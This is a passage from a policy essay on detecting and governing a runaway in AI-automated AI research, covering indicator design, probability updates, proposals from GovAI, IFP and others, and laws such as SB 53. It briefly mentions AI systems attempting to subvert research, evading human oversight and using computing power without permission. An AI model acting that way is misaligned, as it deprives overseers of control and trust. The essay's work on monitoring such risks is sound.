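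If a company crossed a threshold, IFP would prefer that the government encourage it to move staff and computing power from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to new uses for existing models. A false alarm would then do less harm, since the resources would still produce something useful. But revenue from the new uses could later pay for more research, so the slowdown might be brief.

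GovAI warns that a badly designed limit could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. This is a strong reason to write the rules before anyone knows which company will reach the threshold first.

### Strengthening a weak signal

An official who has seen AI lead a quarter of research, and puts the probability of a runaway at 44%, does not have to wait for the doubling to revise that estimate. Suppose that, among futures that reach this milestone, a second indicator appears in 80% of those with a runaway and 40% of those without one. Its likelihood ratio is 2, so seeing it raises the probability to about 61%. Its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6, or one-third, and lowers the probability to about 21%.

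These results hold only if the second indicator adds new information. If it only repeats the first, for example because both come from the same staff survey, the probability stays at 44%. If it partly repeats the first and has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability rises to 54%.

A second indicator also protects against measurement errors. Suppose two reports are each positive 80% of the time when AI really leads a quarter of research and 30% of the time when it does not. If their errors are independent, the results are:

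| Rule | Positive when AI leads a quarter | Positive when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Either report is enough | 96% | 51% |
| Both reports are necessary | 64% | 9% |

A government could start preparing if either report is positive and restrict companies only if both are. But if the two reports always make the same mistakes, requiring both to be positive still gives a 30% false positive rate.

The best indicators to combine are therefore those that fail for different reasons. Chan and colleagues describe 14 metrics and recommend four for confidential reporting to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing power. Subversion attempts are better evidence about loss of control than about the speed of progress. The next table includes two of these four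 metrics and two others from the same paper that bear on a runaway.

| Indicator | Possible sign of a runaway | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use of computing power | More goes to running AI for internal research | Changes in customer demand also alter the split |
| Researchers' time | People move from doing experiments to directing and checking AI | Software misses thinking done away from the screen |
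| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff adopt AI's proposals for training runs or research priorities with few changes | Staff may understate AI's influence |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | It falls faster than before | It does not reveal whether AI caused the improvement |

Staff could raise the share of work that AI leads by inventing easy tasks for it, but those tasks would hardly affect how much computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score. A human researcher's idea could reduce that computing power without changing how researchers spend their time. If all four indicators moved together, it would be hard to find a single explanation other than AI automating research.

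The data that Cunningham and colleagues request from companies would show whether the gains could compound. They found no public figures on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems that do research. In their model, the effect of better AI on research effort depends directly on the share of research spending that goes to running these systems. Existing estimates imply that one extra ECI point is roughly equivalent to running 15% to 30% more AI researchers.

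By those estimates, feedback would sustain itself only if each ECI point added about 15% to total research effort. Even if one point were worth 30% more AI researchers, a company would need to spend about half its research budget on running them to reach that 15%. If the return to research were 2.1 instead of 1, a quarter of the budget would be enough. A reported share of 5% would therefore be reassuring, while 40% would be a reason for closer inspection. These thresholds are rough because the estimates behind them are out of date and come from separate studies of different tasks and models.

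Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If managers expected almost no extra progress from more researchers alone, a large AI workforce would probably achieve little without more chips. The answers would be opinions, with all the weaknesses of other staff surveys, but an auditor could collect them in weeks.

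Even a good set of indicators could miss a sudden change. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might do nearly all research tasks while one human job, such as setting the research direction, holds back progress. Automating that job could accelerate progress dramatically but would barely change a measure of how many tasks AI does. Governments should therefore track each remaining human job separately instead of averaging them into a single index.

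### What the main proposals would do

GovAI's paper comes closest to a staged plan. It argues that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because a runaway would move faster than normal policymaking. It would apply the strongest reporting and auditing duties to companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or passes a threshold that policymakers would choose. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among its authors, so the proposal has some support inside the companies that would have to comply.

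In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In response, IFP found the case for immediate restrictions unproven but recommended 23 preparatory measures. Its tests for such measures include whether they would have low costs or clear benefits even if automated research turns out to be harmless, and whether they avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious companies. The measures include a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and guidelines that would specify risk thresholds and the response to each.

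GovAI and IFP disagree about compulsory reporting. GovAI wants governments to consider requiring standard indicators of automation. IFP would leave most of these to voluntary publication and use the law for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and the documents that describe how companies want their models to behave. Voluntary publication avoids fixing a poor set of indicators in law. But IFP also says that companies now disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all, so GovAI has the better argument on the few indicators that would trigger a response.

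Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds, developed at a workshop with 20 participants. A company reaches Threshold One when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than dismissing half of its software engineers and researchers. Suppose 100 people work *u* times as fast with AI. Giving up AI would lose 100(*u* − 1) units of work, which is more than the 50*u* lost by dismissing half the staff when *u* is above 2. If Anthropic's staff were even roughly right that AI quadrupled their output, the company has already passed Threshold One.

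Clymer and colleagues want a company to understand, by that point, how its systems are trained and tested for safety, even where AI does the work. They also want the company to be able to detect AI agents that use large amounts of computing power without permission. These safeguards would be useful even if progress never accelerated.

Threshold Two is the point at which AI agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year. They would need help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Before then, companies should have secured their software against theft and be ready to tell their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks. Clymer and colleagues propose no specific metric for Threshold Two, accept that AI may never reach it, and describe both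 of their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Threshold Two is too close to a runaway to warn of one, but it is a useful deadline for security work.

### What the law requires

CSET noted that the first transparency laws for advanced AI did not focus on indicators of research automation. As of late 2026, this is still broadly true of the best-known laws, although they cover some risks of using AI inside a company.

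California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal models. According to IFP, neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research, and neither would have forced OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

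The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used for training, as Chan and colleagues note. This helps outsiders estimate how fast algorithms are improving, but not how much of the improvement is due to AI. GovAI concludes that rules such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the California and New York laws either cover internal research inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report. An official who wanted to know what share of a company's research is led by AI would still depend mainly on what the company chose to disclose.

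Bills in the United States Congress would narrow the gap. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, is closer to a trigger because it would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Its reach would depend heavily on how regulators interpreted "materially", since a broad reading might include even modest coding uplift.

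### How staging can fail

A government that takes the early steps may never take the later ones. It could collect reports for years, treat that as enough and do nothing when a company passes the next milestone. One sign of this would be that reports accumulate without any recorded decisions. Another would be that officials redefine a threshold each time a company approaches it, much as Anthropic dropped its pause pledge before having to honour it. A law could require officials to decide within 30 days of a milestone whether to take the next step, and to publish their reasons if they decide against it.

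Confirmation may also come too late. In the worked example, AI leads a quarter of research one year before a runaway. If auditors need six months to confirm this and a legislature needs another year to pass limits, the law passes six months after the runaway. If the law already exists and officials can apply it within a month, five months remain. Officials can check for this problem in advance by running an exercise and adding up the time taken by measurement, decision and enforcement. If the total is longer than the expected lead time, they should begin the slowest step on weaker evidence.

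Failures of a staged response can be hardest to notice when the only indicators come from the companies being watched. Once a milestone triggers duties, a company that used to advertise its use of AI has a reason to understate it. Chan and colleagues warn that fear of government intervention could lead companies to do this. Warning signs include several companies reporting figures just below a threshold, frequent changes in definitions, and auditors who cannot reproduce a company's numbers.

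Governments can reduce this dependence by using information that companies do not control. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders use public sources to estimate how many researchers a company has and how much computing power it uses. These estimates will be rough, but a company that reported no growth in automation while its use of chips for internal research rose sharply would have to explain the difference. Whistleblowers can also help. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger, but it does not protect everyone who only thinks a published number is wrong.

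### Acting firmly now or only gathering information

Those who want firm action now can point out that responses are already behind the schedule in the table. Anthropic reports that AI leads 26% of its research, which is enough to start the first four steps, but mandatory reporting of automation indicators has barely begun, and the best outside audit covered one company for eleven weeks. If security takes years to build, every month of further study reduces the chance that it will be ready in time.

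Supporters of early limits can also cite CSET's conclusion that new data may not settle the experts' dispute, so a government that waits for agreement could act only after a runaway has started. They would rather have limits set while companies can still comply gradually than an emergency halt imposed later.

The case for only gathering information is that nobody yet knows what the limits should prevent. IFP notes that full automation of AI research might do no more than continue the present trend, and that Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. METR's later finding about Anthropic is serious evidence against this view, but it rests mainly on the company's own index. A limit based on this result might restrict the wrong activity, delay medical research and defences against cyberattacks, and give officials power they could misuse.

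Many researchers seem to make a similar distinction. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026), which reports on the 25 interviews discussed earlier, found that participants were split over whether regulators should set "red lines", but almost all favoured measures that increase transparency. Transparency measures are therefore politically easier, at least among these researchers, though measures with such broad support may change little.

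The evidence justifies doing more than improving visibility, but it does not yet justify limiting the pace of development. Reporting, auditors and contingency plans are worthwhile even at probabilities well below 44%, and the attack on Hugging Face justifies tighter security whether or not a runaway is coming. Limits would be easier to justify if a second measurement that did not rely on Anthropic's index also found a sustained doubling due to AI.

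The strongest objection to waiting for that measurement is that passing a law takes time. A legislature could address this by passing the limits now but leaving them inactive until an independent body confirms the evidence. Companies would know what to expect, and the government would not have to start drafting in the last few months. Opponents could reasonably reply that having such a power in law, even a dormant one, makes abuse easier. The law would therefore need to define the evidence narrowly, apply to every company that meets the threshold, and expire if unused within a few years.
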